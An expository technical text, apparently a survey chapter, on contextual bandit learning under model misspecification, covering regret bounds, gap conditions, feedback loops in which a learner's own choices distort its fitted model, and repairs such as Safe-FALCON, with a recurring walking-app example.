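Assuming sparsity, meaning that only s of the d weights differ from zero, also helps when s is very small. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* shows that a learner can then find an action within a constant multiple of ε of the best by trying on the order of (d/ε)^s actions, which is no longer exponential in d. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 actions for s = 1 and 100 million for s = 2. The paper also proves that the number of tries must be exponential in s if the error has to stay below order sε. If an error of order sε or more is acceptable, a number polynomial in s/ε is enough.

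### General classes with K actions

For a general class F, the number of actions takes the place of the number of features. Foster and Rakhlin's per-round bound for SquareCB, 2K/γ + (γ/4)e_t², holds without realizability, so only the limit on the squared errors e_t² changes. Some function in F stays within ε of f*, so the oracle's guarantee limits their expected sum to Reg_Sq(T) + ε²T. With the best choice of γ, expected regret is then at most

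√( 2KT · Reg_Sq(T) ) + ε√(2K) · T.

For the walking app, with three messages and ε = 0.05, the second term is 0.12 per round. With 1,000 actions it would be 2.2, which guarantees nothing when rewards are between 0 and 1. The factor √K appears because the prediction for an action with probability 1/K can be off by √K times the root-mean-square error. For linear rewards with few actions, √K may be smaller than √d. Qin and Zhang's term εT√D covers both cases.

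### When the best action is clearly better

All these bounds hold for the worst rewards compatible with a given ε. They don't depend on how much better the best action is than the others, which matters a great deal. If the best action leads by 0.3 and no prediction is off by more than 0.1, the predictions still rank it first.

*On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for linear rewards, learning is efficient if ε is below about Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest nonzero difference, in any round, between the best action's mean reward and another's. The paper's algorithm, DS-OFUL, is LinUCB except that it adds a round to the regression only if the chosen action's width exceeds a threshold of about Δ/√d.

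Ignoring logarithms, only about d²/Δ² rounds can have such a large width, because each of them adds data where the learner has little. The model error adds at most ε times the square root of the number of rounds used to the confidence radius, or about εd/Δ. If ε is at most Δ/√d, this is at most √d, which is no larger than the allowance for noise. In all other rounds, the width is small enough to keep the regret below Δ. Every suboptimal action has regret of at least Δ, so the learner must be choosing an optimal one. Total regret is therefore of order d²/Δ with high probability, no matter how large T is.

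DS-OFUL requires Δ as an input. Zhang and colleagues show that SupLinUCB, an older algorithm that runs several regressions at different levels of precision, achieves the same order of regret without it. They also adapt the hidden-action construction to show that if ε is at least 3Δ√(8 log K/(d−1)), regret grows in proportion to T as long as T is at most of order K. For larger T, the learner can do just as well with an ordinary bandit algorithm that ignores the features.

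The two thresholds match only if you ignore constants and logarithms. With d = 100, K = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, the lower bound applies once ε reaches 0.22, more than twice the gap. For rewards between 0 and 1 and vectors of length at most 1, the positive theorem for DS-OFUL requires ε below about 0.00002. Neither theorem covers the values in between.

The experiments suggest that most of this range is harmless for typical features. Zhang and colleagues generated 100 actions with 16 random features, model errors of ±0.02 and a gap of about 0.18, and ran each algorithm eight times for 10,000 rounds:

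| Algorithm | Average total regret | Regret in the last 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 405 | 4.9 |
| DS-OFUL, threshold 0.05 | 236 | 0 |
| DS-OFUL, threshold 0.13 | 1,790 | 174 |
| SupLinUCB | 748 | 0 |

The simple rule Δ/√d gives a limit of 0.045, so an error of 0.02 should be tolerable, and it was. The theorem's condition would have required an error some 300 times smaller. Even unmodified LinUCB had regret of only about 0.005 per round by the end, compared with ε√d = 0.08. However, DS-OFUL depends on a sensible threshold, because it discards data it needs if the threshold is too high.

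Their test on photographs is less reassuring. The learner was shown a cat and a dog and had to pick the cat, using 512 features from a pretrained image network, so Δ = 1 and Δ/√d = 0.044. To control the misspecification level, the researchers fitted a linear function to all 25,000 images and kept only those whose labels it matched to within a set limit. A limit of 0.05 left 4,850 images. The algorithm did clearly worse with a limit of 0.5, which still excluded about one image in six.

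A positive smallest gap is a strong requirement when contexts vary continuously. In the earlier example with rewards of x² and 0.2, the gap is arbitrarily small near the point where the two cross, so Δ = 0 and the theorem does not apply. Yet choosing the wrong action near the crossing adds almost no regret. A more natural condition would allow model errors in proportion to the gap in each context.

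### Errors in proportion to the gap

Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, define such a condition for a fixed set of actions. A function f is a gap-adjusted approximation of the true rewards f* with parameter ρ < 1 if, for every action a,

| f(a) − f*(a) | ≤ ρ · ( best reward − f*(a) ).

With ρ = 0.1, the function may be off by 0.05 for an action that is 0.5 worse than the best, but only by 0.001 for an action that is 0.01 worse. It must be exactly right for the best action, so f and f* have the same best actions and the same highest reward.

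The regret proof is a small change to the one for LinUCB. Under realizability, the regret r_t in round t is at most 2β_t w_t, where w_t is the width of the chosen action. Now the true regret can exceed the regret according to f, but by no more than ρ r_t, so

r_t ≤ 2β_t w_t + ρ r_t, and hence r_t ≤ 2β_t w_t / (1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.1 the bound rises by 11%, and regret still grows as √T. The regret also limits the errors that enter the regression, because the learner plays better actions as it improves, and the linear function fits the rewards of those actions more closely.

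However, the proof guarantees that the confidence ellipsoid keeps containing f only if ρ is below about 1/(8d√log T). With d = 100 and a million rounds, that is about 0.0004, so the model's error on an action 0.5 worse than the best can be at most 0.0002. The paper's introduction omits the factor d and gives the condition as 1/√log T, which is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds. Liu and colleagues conjecture that a new algorithm could handle any ρ < 1.

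*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial solution using phased elimination, which tests a batch of actions, drops those that look clearly worse, and repeats with more data. The algorithm tolerates a ρ of order 1/√d, which does not shrink as T grows. For d = 100 that is 0.1 up to constants, about 250 times what the LinUCB proof allows. It also needs only about log T batches, which is useful when changing the policy is expensive.

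The factor of 1/√d is the same as in the gap threshold. If no error exceeds Δ/√d, then every suboptimal action has an error of at most 1/√d times its own gap. The gap-adjusted condition allows much larger errors for bad actions but no error for the best one, while Zhang and colleagues allow an error of ε everywhere. A weaker version of the condition lets f be too high or too low by the same constant for all actions, so f can be wrong about the highest reward. Even then, f must give nearly the correct difference in reward between the best action and any nearly optimal one.

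### Large errors that preserve the best action

The condition in *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) requires every possible projection to rank the best action first, but doesn't limit the size of the errors. The projection depends on how often the learner plays each action, but under this condition it doesn't matter which one the learner ends up with.

Their main example has two actions, no contexts, and a single feature, which is 3 for the first action and 1 for the second. The model therefore predicts rewards of 3θ and θ. Suppose the true rewards are 20 and 3. Fitting the first action exactly would require θ = 20/3 ≈ 6.67, and fitting the second would require θ = 3. Without noise, the least-squares estimate is a weighted average of these two numbers, whatever data the learner collects. The estimate is therefore positive, which makes 3θ larger than θ, so the learner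 always correctly prefers the first action.

The next table gives this example and their second one, which has rewards of 20 and 18. The last two rows apply the same calculation to other rewards.

| True rewards | ε | Gap | Possible θ | Action with the highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 3 | 2.75 | 17 | 3 to 6.67 | First (correct) |
| 20 and 18 | 8.5 | 2 | 6.67 to 18 | First (correct) |
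| 2 and 3 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.67 to 3 | First (wrong) |
| 20 and −1 | 5.75 | 21 | −1 to 6.67 | Depends on the data |

When the rewards are 20 and 18, the model error is more than four times the gap, far above what the gap threshold allows, but the learner still chooses the better action. When they are 2 and 3, the error is much smaller, but the learner loses 1 in every round forever. When they are 20 and −1, the estimate becomes negative if the second action makes up more than 60 out of every 61 observations. A learner that starts with such data would prefer the second action, which is worse, and keep collecting observations of it.

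Banerjee and Gopalan call the set of reward vectors for which every projection ranks the best action first the robust observation region. For linear models they give an exact finite test:

1. Take any d actions with linearly independent features and solve for the weights that fit their true rewards exactly.
2. Check that these weights rank the best action first.
3. Repeat for every such set of d actions. The rewards are in the region if and only if all the checks succeed.

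The test covers all possible data because every weighted least-squares fit is an average of these exact solutions. If two solutions both rank the same action first, so does any average of them.

For rewards in the interior of this region, the standard algorithms LinUCB and ε-greedy have regret of order √T without modification. LinUCB's regret is of order d√T. In round t, ε-greedy picks a random action with probability 1/√t and otherwise picks the action with the highest prediction. (Here ε is an exploration rate, not a measure of misspecification.) Random exploration adds at most about 2√T times the largest gap to the regret of ε-greedy, and it ensures that the average observed reward of every action approaches its true mean. Once all these averages are within some distance δ of the truth, they also lie in the region, and the best action has the highest prediction. The proof for LinUCB is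 harder because LinUCB does not explore at random. It bounds how often LinUCB plays suboptimal actions.

The bound for ε-greedy includes the distance δ from the edge of the region but not the size of the model error, and δ can matter just as much. With two actions and δ = 0.1, the failure probability in the proof becomes negligible only after about a million rounds.

*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2026), a conference version of the work, describes robust problems as a broad class and offers this as an explanation for the practical success of approximate models. In the two-action example, whether a problem is robust depends only on the signs and order of the rewards. If all directions in the plane of reward pairs are equally likely, a quarter of problems are robust, and in another quarter the learner prefers the wrong action whatever the data. In the remaining half,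 where one reward is positive and the other negative, the outcome depends on the data.

Banerjee and Gopalan describe a different class, for two actions, that can do much better. It contains only pairs of nearly equal rewards. If each pair must lie within a distance of 0.1 from the line of equal rewards, the closest match to rewards of 20 and 3 is about 11.57 and 11.43. Both predictions are off by more than 8, but their order is right, and the closest match also preserves the order of every other pair of unequal rewards.

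The condition is harder to meet with contexts. There must be finitely many contexts, each with positive probability, and every projection must rank the best action first in each one. The earlier line fitted to x² fails this condition because its policy switches actions too early.

### What a developer can check in advance

The conditions that guarantee low regret all refer to the true rewards. To check that ε is below Δ/√d, a developer would need to know the largest model error and the smallest gap. SupLinUCB can run without either number, but nobody can tell beforehand whether its guarantee applies. Checking the gap-adjusted condition requires the exact reward of the best action, or at least the exact differences between its reward and those of the other actions. The test for the robust observation region takes the mean reward of every action as input, and a developer who had those could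 already pick the best action. The test also quickly becomes infeasible, because 1,000 actions with 10 features have about 10²³ subsets to check. Banerjee and Gopalan say their theory explains why learning works and is not a method for designing features.

Lattimore and colleagues define a factor λ, computed from the features alone, that measures how far errors can spread from q tested actions to the rest. Each set of q tests has a largest value that a linear function can reach on any action while staying between −1 and 1 on the tested ones, and λ is the smallest of these values over all such sets. If the model error is at most ε, no learner can guarantee estimates within ε(1 + λ) of all the true rewards after q tests, but a learner can guarantee an error just above ε(1 + 2λ). In the example with 100 single-feature actions and one that combines them all, λ is 10 for 100 tests. Searching all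 sets of tests takes a lot of computation when the list of actions is long, but the value for any one set is an upper limit on λ.

The other check follows from the definition of the robust region. If an action's features are a weighted average of other actions' features, its predicted reward is the same weighted average of theirs, so no linear function can rank it strictly first. Suppose the walking app describes its messages only by length, as one, two or three lines, and predicts a reward of θ times the length. The three-line message has the highest prediction if θ is positive, and the one-line message does if θ is negative. If users respond best to two lines, the model will never rank that message strictly first, however much data it is fitted to.

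## Learners that choose their own data: how a wrong model misleads them

A bandit learner's actions affect which data it collects, and under misspecification the best-fitting function in the model class depends on those data. A learner can therefore find a good model, act on it, and collect data that lead the next fit to a worse one, unless the best-fitting function ranks the best action first under every possible data distribution.

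### A good policy that spoils its own data

Krishnamurthy and colleagues show this with two actions and a single context x, uniform between 0 and 1. In the walking app, x could be the morning's warmth. Suppose a message suggesting an outdoor walk has a reward of 1 on warm mornings, when x is above 0.5, and 0 on cold ones, while a message suggesting the stairs has a reward of 0.5 every morning. The optimal policy sends the walk message on warm mornings and the stairs message on cold ones, for an average reward of 0.75. The learner fits a straight line to each message's rewards.

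If the app picks messages at random, the line for the walk message approaches 1.5x − 0.25, and the line for the stairs message is exactly 0.5. The lines cross at x = 0.5, so the fitted policy is optimal, even though some predictions for the walk message are off by 0.5.

Acting on this fit, the app now sends the walk message only on warm mornings, when the message is always worth 1. A line fitted to those mornings alone is flat at 1, so the walk message now has the higher prediction on cold mornings too. If the app follows this prediction, it loses 0.5 on every cold morning, or 0.25 per round on average.

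Exploration helps, but the app has to do a lot of it. In the next table, the app has unlimited data and sends the walk message on every warm morning and on a fixed share of cold ones.

| Share of cold mornings with the walk message | Fitted line for the walk message | Fitted policy sends it above | Loss per round of the fitted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50x − 0.25 | x = 0.50 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.45x − 0.18 | x = 0.47 | 0.02 |
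| 20% | 1.25x | x = 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 1.00x + 0.21 | x = 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.70x + 0.44 | x = 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 0% | 1 | always | 0.25 |

When the share of walk messages on cold mornings is below about 4%, the fitted policy always sends the walk message. Each walk message on a cold morning adds 0.5 to regret, so an algorithm designed for √T regret keeps reducing that share, which corresponds to moving down the table.

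Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran LinUCB on this problem with little noise, refitting the model after every 100 observations. After a few hundred observations, the fit was close to the best line and regret was small. Then the fit drifted away from that line as the app's own choices changed the data, and regret per round rose again. The average over 100 runs shows the same fall and rise.

### Confidence intervals around the wrong line

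Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct a family of problems in which confidence intervals fail to protect the learner, even though they should stay wide where it has no data. In one of these problems, the walk message is worth 1 on the warmest 5% of mornings and 0.1 on all others. The value of the stairs message falls linearly from 1 at x = 0 to 0.26 at x = 0.95. With random data, the two fitted lines cross exactly at 0.95, and the fitted policy is again optimal.

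Under that policy, the app sees the walk message only on the warmest mornings, and the fitted line is again flat at 1. That line is above the line for the stairs message everywhere, so the new policy always sends the walk message and loses about 0.50 per round. If the warmest 5% becomes the warmest 1% or 0.1%, the loss stays above 0.4275, even though the mean squared error of the best linear fit shrinks toward zero.

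LinUCB's intervals narrow around the flat line because their width depends on which features the learner has observed, not on how well a line fits the rewards. With n walk messages spread over the warmest 5% of mornings, the width w at x = 0 is about 68/√n, which is 0.07 after a million messages. The interval for the coldest morning is then close to 1, although the true value is 0.1.

The argument requires a long run of data from the optimal policy, which LinUCB would not produce. Once its line for the walk message was flat at 1, it would send that message on colder mornings and receive rewards of 0.1. The example therefore proves that the intervals are invalid, but not that LinUCB would lose 0.43 per round forever. The model error is also small only on average. Any line is off by at least 0.45 next to the jump, so the uniform level ε is at least that large, and a bound stated in ε would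 already allow for a large loss.

### Good and bad epochs in FALCON+

Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, ran 50 simulations of FALCON+ on the problem with the jump at 0.5, this time with much noisier rewards. Epoch m began at about round 2^m. In each epoch, the algorithm used lines fitted only to the previous epoch's data and set its exploitation parameter γ as if the true rewards were linear.

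Individual runs alternated between very low and very high regret from one epoch to the next. Average regret fell at first and then began to rise, and the fitted lines did not appear to converge.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues trace the cycle through the epochs. For about the first seven epochs, γ is small, the algorithm chooses almost at random, and the fitted lines are close to the best ones. By epoch 8, γ is large enough that the algorithm follows these lines and chooses almost optimally. Its data then contain very few walk messages on cold mornings. (At γ = 400, for example, inverse gap weighting would send the walk message on fewer than 2% of them.) This makes the fit for epoch 9 bad, so the algorithm sends the walk message on cold mornings too. The data now include enough of these messages for the fit for epoch 10 to be good again. By then γ is larger still, which makes the next set of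 data even more one-sided.

This cycle occurs because γ keeps rising after the predictions have stopped improving, not because of the noise, so larger epochs do not end it.

### Repairs that need the error level

Lattimore and colleagues fix LinUCB by adding an ε-dependent term to each action's score. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) instead widens the confidence radius after t rounds from order √d to order √d + ε√t, enough to cover how far model errors can shift the estimate.

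Both repairs require the learner to know ε. Foster and colleagues point out that it appears impossible to estimate either the uniform level or their average version of it without knowing the true mean rewards. When contexts rarely repeat, a reward 0.1 above the fitted line could be noise or model error.

Epsilon-FALCON, the algorithm in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' earlier paper, keeps the projection fixed instead. In each epoch it chooses actions uniformly at random in a fraction p of the rounds and runs a version of FALCON in the rest. It then finds the set of functions in F that fit the random data almost as well as the best one, and picks the function in this set that fits the other data best. The random data always have the same projection, so the set shrinks toward that projection, and one-sided data from the other rounds can no longer move the fit away from it.

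For a class with d parameters, regret is of order

√( KTd log log T ) + KT√( b/√p ) + pT,

where b is the mean squared error of the best function in F under random actions. The last term is the cost of the random rounds. A larger p reduces the middle term, and the best choice of p makes the two together of order K^(4/5) b^(2/5) T. That choice requires knowing b. The method also requires F to be convex, which ensures that there is only one best function to converge to.

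### Detecting a fall in rewards

The 2021 paper by Krishnamurthy and colleagues does without b by monitoring rewards. Its algorithm, Safe-FALCON, works as follows:

1. It runs FALCON+ with slightly more exploration, in epochs that double in length.
2. After each epoch, it computes a lower confidence bound on the average reward of the rule it used to choose actions, and it keeps the highest bound so far. The optimal policy must earn at least that much.
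3. After 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds of each epoch, it checks its total reward over all t rounds so far. This should be at least t times the highest bound, minus the regret that FALCON+ could have under realizability and an allowance for noise.
4. If the total is lower, it switches permanently to the rule with the highest bound and stops refitting.

Under realizability, the check almost never fails, and Safe-FALCON keeps the regret bound of FALCON+. Under misspecification, regret falls as usual until the estimation error is about as small as the model error. By then the algorithm has a near-optimal rule and a lower bound on its performance. If later epochs do much worse, the check fails and the algorithm returns to that rule or one at least about as good. If the check never fails, total reward has stayed high enough for the theorem to hold.

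The resulting regret is of order √(KB) · T plus the regret of FALCON+ under realizability. Each way of choosing actions that depends on the context only through a function in F produces a data distribution, and the best function in F has some mean squared error on that distribution. B is the largest of these errors. The algorithm does not need to know B.

In simulations of the example with the jump, a version of Safe-FALCON that also checks each epoch's average reward detected the problem some time after epoch 12. Regret then stayed constant instead of rising.

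Detection is slow because the check must allow for any regret the theory permits. For two actions, it allows about 29√ξ per round, where ξ is the assumed squared estimation error. To detect a loss of 0.25 per round, the algorithm needs ξ below about 0.00008. If ξ is 10/n for n observations, that takes about 130,000 observations. The learner stops learning after the switch, so any regret from its chosen rule persists. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest continued experimentation after the switch as future work.

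### Running copies with different error levels

Foster and colleagues keep learning throughout. They run about log T copies of a version of SquareCB, where copy m assumes an error level of e^(−m). For a million rounds that is 13 copies, with assumed levels of 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and so on, down to about 0.000002. The assumed level limits how far a copy may exploit its predictions, since γ never exceeds √d divided by that level. (With K separate actions, d equals K.)

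A master algorithm selects one copy in each round. The master is itself a bandit algorithm, and the copies are its actions. The selected copy chooses that round's action and learns from the reward. But a good copy needs data to perform well. If the master rarely selects it early on, it performs badly, which can lead the master to select it even less.

To correct for this, each copy weights its observations by the inverse of the probability with which the master selected it. This multiplies part of the copy's regret bound by √ρ, where 1/ρ is the copy's lowest selection probability so far, and ρ could be very large. Foster and colleagues use a master whose own regret bound contains a negative term of the same form, so the two terms cancel.

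The master's parameters can be set without knowing ε, using only d, T and the regression oracle's guarantee. Such a master generally needs the best copy's regret bound in advance, and here part of that bound comes from model error, which depends on ε. But √ρ multiplies only the part that comes from estimation, so the parameters don't depend on the model error.

Unless the true error is negligible, some copy assumes a level within a factor of e of it. That mismatch raises the error term in the copy's bound by at most about half. For linear rewards, total regret is of order

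d√T log T + ε_T √d · T.

Here ε_T is the square root of the average squared error of the best function in F, as Foster and colleagues define it. Averaging makes the bound robust to rare but large errors. If an adversary corrupts 100 rounds out of a million, ε_T is at most of order 0.01, even if the rewards in those rounds are completely wrong.

Foster and colleagues' bound holds for any contexts that an adversary fixes in advance, while Safe-FALCON needs contexts from a fixed distribution. However, Safe-FALCON works with ordinary least squares on past data, while their method needs an online oracle. Safe-FALCON also avoids a factor of √(log T), about 3.7 for a million rounds, that their master algorithm introduces even under realizability.

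### Methods for linear rewards

For a fixed list of actions with linear features, phased elimination can run without knowing ε. *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) extends this to changing contexts from a fixed distribution by reducing the problem to one without contexts. Not knowing ε multiplies the usual error term, ε√d · T, by log T, because a phase may drop the best action in favor of one that is worse by about ε√d, and these losses can add up over about log T phases. With d = 100, ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, the logarithm raises the term from 0.1 to 1.4 per round, so the bound guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

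Takemura and colleagues removed this penalty, up to smaller logarithmic factors, in *A Parameter-Free Algorithm for Misspecified Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021). With K actions whose features may change from round to round, their algorithm has regret of order √(dT log K) + ε√d · T with high probability. The bound depends on the uniform misspecification level ε, but the algorithm does not take ε as an input and needs no master algorithm.

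| Method | Needs the error level? | Measure of error | Error term in regret | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-FALCON | Yes, for the best p | Mean squared error b under random actions | K^(4/5) b^(2/5) T | Convex class |
| Safe-FALCON | No | Average error √B | √(KB) · T | Stops learning after the switch |
| Copies with a master | No | Average error ε_T | ε_T √d · T | Online regression oracle |
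| Phased elimination | No | Uniform level ε | ε√d · T log T | Linear rewards |
| Takemura and colleagues' algorithm | No | Uniform level ε | ε√d · T | Linear rewards |

All five error terms grow in proportion to T. These methods prevent the feedback loop from making the error arbitrarily worse, but they do not recover what the class cannot represent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that part of the loss is unavoidable for learners whose action probabilities depend on the context only through functions in F. Suppose there are K kinds of morning, each of K messages works on only one kind, and no function in F depends on the kind of morning. Every policy from such a class earns 1/K of what the optimal policy earns, a loss of √((K−1)B) per round that better data cannot reduce.

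The bounds can also be much too pessimistic. In the example with the jump at 0.5, the best linear fit would always choose the right message, although its root-mean-square error for the walk message is 0.25. Before constants, the error terms for Safe-FALCON and for the copies with a master are 0.35 per round. Always sending the walk message loses only 0.25 per round, so the theorems guarantee nothing useful here.

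### Bayesian learners

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over hypotheses and updates it with each observation. Berk proved in 1966 that when the model is misspecified, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence, with the average taken over the true distribution. The result assumes independent data and regularity conditions.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two possibilities, a 40% or a 70% chance of heads. The Kullback-Leibler divergences from the fair coin to these hypotheses are 0.020 and 0.087, so each toss adds an average of 0.067 to the log-odds in favor of 40%. A learner that starts with even odds and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses ends with odds of about 800 to 1 for 40%. It is almost certain of a false hypothesis because the other one fits worse. If the hypotheses are reward functions with normal noise of known variance,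 the divergence is proportional to the squared error, so the posterior concentrates on the least-squares projection of the true reward function.

Berk's theorem takes the data distribution as given. In 2016 Esponda and Pouzo introduced Berk-Nash equilibrium for agents whose actions affect their data. For a single learner, a policy and a belief form such an equilibrium if the policy is optimal given the belief, and the belief puts probability only on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth on the data that the policy generates. Behavior may never settle down, but they showed, roughly, that if it does, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

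The app with the jump at 0.5 has such an equilibrium. Suppose it sends the walk message whenever x exceeds some threshold c.

- At c = 0.5, the optimal threshold, the fitted line is flat at 1, and the app would rather send the walk message every morning.
- At c = 0, the fitted line is 1.5x − 0.25, and the app would rather switch at 0.5.
- At c ≈ 0.419, the fitted line is about 1.24x − 0.02. It crosses 0.5 at x ≈ 0.419, so the app has no reason to change.

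At this equilibrium, the app loses 0.5 on every morning between 0.419 and 0.5, or about 0.04 per round forever. The app has evidence of the mistake, because on those mornings it predicts a reward between 0.5 and 0.6 and the average reward is 0. But a straight line cannot fit those rewards better without fitting the warmer mornings worse. The optimal policy is not an equilibrium, because a learner that follows it collects data that move the learner away from it.

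Whether the app reaches the equilibrium depends on how it uses past data. If it refits on only its latest batch and starts with a threshold of 0.43, the next thresholds are about 0.38 and 0.48. It then alternates between always sending the walk message and switching at 0.5, much as FALCON+ does. If it pools all its data, each new batch changes the fit less, and the threshold can settle at 0.419.

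Thompson sampling does not solve the problem either. It draws a reward function from the posterior in each round and takes the best action under that function. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that in their family of problems, data from the optimal policy make its posterior concentrate on the same flat line that misleads LinUCB.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the environment open

In the standard bandit setting, each hypothesis gives a mean reward for every action. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), each hypothesis instead gives a credal set for every action, meaning a closed, convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. In each round, the outcome comes from some distribution in the chosen action's set. That distribution can depend on the whole history, so the theory treats it as an adversary's choice.

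The framework also changes the comparator. An action's value is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its credal set, and regret is

Reg(T) = T · max over a of ( min over P in H(a) of E_P[ r ] ) − E[ total reward ],

where H(a) is the true credal set of action a. Kosoy calculates the expected total reward against the worst adversary that these sets allow.

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighborhood drive to the beach or to the cinema. Their total number of trips has a fixed but unknown average, but the split between the two can change unpredictably with the weather, the films or the lights themselves. Drivers wait 7.5 seconds on average at a light that is red for 30 seconds and green for 30, and 20 seconds at one that is red for 60 and green for 30. If the beach road has the shorter wait and the cinema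 road the longer one, the worst case for these drivers is that everyone goes to the cinema. The comparator is the light setting with the best worst case when traffic on a road that crosses both is also counted.

Kosoy's algorithm has regret of order √T in this example, up to logarithmic factors. No error term grows in proportion to T, even though the city has no model of how drivers choose between the two roads. But the guarantee is weaker than an ordinary regret bound. If everyone goes to the beach every day, lights set for beach traffic would do better, and this notion of regret does not count the difference. Kosoy describes the weaker notion as something accepted in exchange for the weaker assumption.

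*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), which uses the framework's newer name, shows how a learner can work in the linear case, where the unknown constraints are linear equations on the average outcome. The paper's simplest algorithm repeats one action for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps an ellipsoid that represents the averages seen so far and enlarges it whenever a new average falls outside. For the next block, it picks the action with the best worst case within the ellipsoid, or an action for which the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome yet.

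The learner may never discover the full constraints, but it only needs to know about the outcomes the adversary uses. If the adversary uses new ones, the ellipsoid grows, which can happen only about log n times. Regret is of order n + T/√n up to logarithms, which is T^(2/3) for the best block length. A more elaborate algorithm achieves √T regret in polynomial time when the sets of actions and outcomes are both balls. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard. Their motivation is AI alignment, where a learner's environment may contain agents as complex as itself, which makes realizability especially doubtful.

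The framework still assumes that the class contains the true hypothesis, though this is easier to satisfy when each hypothesis leaves more unspecified. It also doesn't automatically cover ordinary misspecification, such as a mean reward within 0.05 of a linear function, because that condition is an inequality and the linear theory allows only equations. If the reward is the only feedback, the equations must either fix its mean exactly or leave it unrestricted. Kosoy notes that simple problems with inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret. The traffic example works because the city observes the number of trips on each road as well as the total waiting time.

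## Generalized linear, kernel and neural network classes

A developer can also reduce the approximation error ε by using a larger class, but the learner then needs more data to choose among its members. For linear rewards with d features, the regret bound has the form d√T + ε√d · T. If the developer adds features, the first term increases, but ε in the second term can decrease.

Suppose the walking app sends one message a day and chooses only the time. Let x run from −1 at midnight to 1 at the next midnight, with 0 at noon, and let the mean reward be

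f*(x) = 1 − √|x|.

A message at noon is worth 1, a message seven minutes from noon is worth 0.9, and one three hours away is worth 0.5. The developer could fit this reward with polynomials of degree n, which have d = n + 1 features. For large n, the best polynomial has a worst-case error of about 0.35/√n. The next table gives both terms of the bound per round after a million rounds, without constants or logarithms.

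| Degree | ε | First term (data) | Second term (model error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.003 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

Raising the degree from 2 to 1,000 cuts ε by a factor of about 20, but the second term barely falls, because √d grows as fast as ε shrinks.

Maran and Szepesvári (2026) describe this obstruction in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*. They argue that phased elimination, even when it knows ε, keeps its confidence intervals so wide that it never stops trying clearly worse actions, whatever the degree. Their example is 1 − √x on [0, 1], for which they give an error of order 1/√n. But this function peaks at the end of the interval, so the error is only about 0.14/n and √n · ε goes to zero. The argument works when the peak is in the middle, as it is here.

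The class and the algorithm cause this loss, not the reward function. The app could divide the day into s equal slots and treat each as a separate action. The best slot's reward is within 1/√s of the optimum, and finding that slot adds regret of about √(sT). With s = √T, total regret is of order T^(3/4), or about 0.06 per round after a million rounds. Maran and Szepesvári leave open whether every algorithm with the standard linear guarantee has the same weakness for some sequence of growing classes. They note that ordinary regression does not have this problem.

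### Generalized linear models

A generalized linear model keeps the weighted sum of features but passes it through a curve μ, the link function:

E[r] = μ( ⟨φ(x, a), θ*⟩ )

*Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* (2016) lists the usual assumptions that the link function is differentiable and that its slope lies between constants c > 0 and L. Since the link is increasing, the best action is the one with the highest weighted sum, as in a linear model.

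The regret bound depends on the constant c because the learner observes rewards but has to estimate the sum. Where the link is nearly flat, very different sums produce nearly the same reward. A learner that knows a reward to within u knows the sum only to within u/c, and converting that uncertainty back into rewards where the link is steeper can multiply it by L. The regret bound in the lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) is therefore of order (L/c)√(dT log|F|). For the logistic function σ, L/c is 38 if the sums range from −5 to 5, and about 5,500 if they range from −10 to 10.

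In the timing example, suppose the developer uses the distance from noon, |x|, as the only feature. The link μ(z) = 1 − √(−z) with z = −|x| reproduces the reward exactly. Its slope is always at least 1/2 but grows without limit near noon, so no finite L exists and the theorem does not apply, even though the model is correct.

A wrong link does little harm here. With a straight line as the link, the best fit is 7/8 − |x|, which is off by up to 1/8. The app still always picks noon, because the reward falls as |x| grows and a least-squares line therefore slopes downward whatever times the app has tried. A wrong linear part is much worse. If the feature is x instead of |x|, then with any increasing link the prediction only rises or only falls over the whole day, so the app sends its message at midnight, when it is worth nothing.

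With several features, a wrong link can also mislead the learner. Suppose the app can send no message, a weather report, a challenge from a friend, or both, with mean rewards of 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. Weights of 1 for the report and 2 for the challenge, with a link that levels off, reproduce these means. A linear model fitted only to days with no message, the report alone or both estimates that the report adds 0.6 and the challenge 0.15. When the app can send just one, it therefore sends the report and never observes that the challenge alone earns more.

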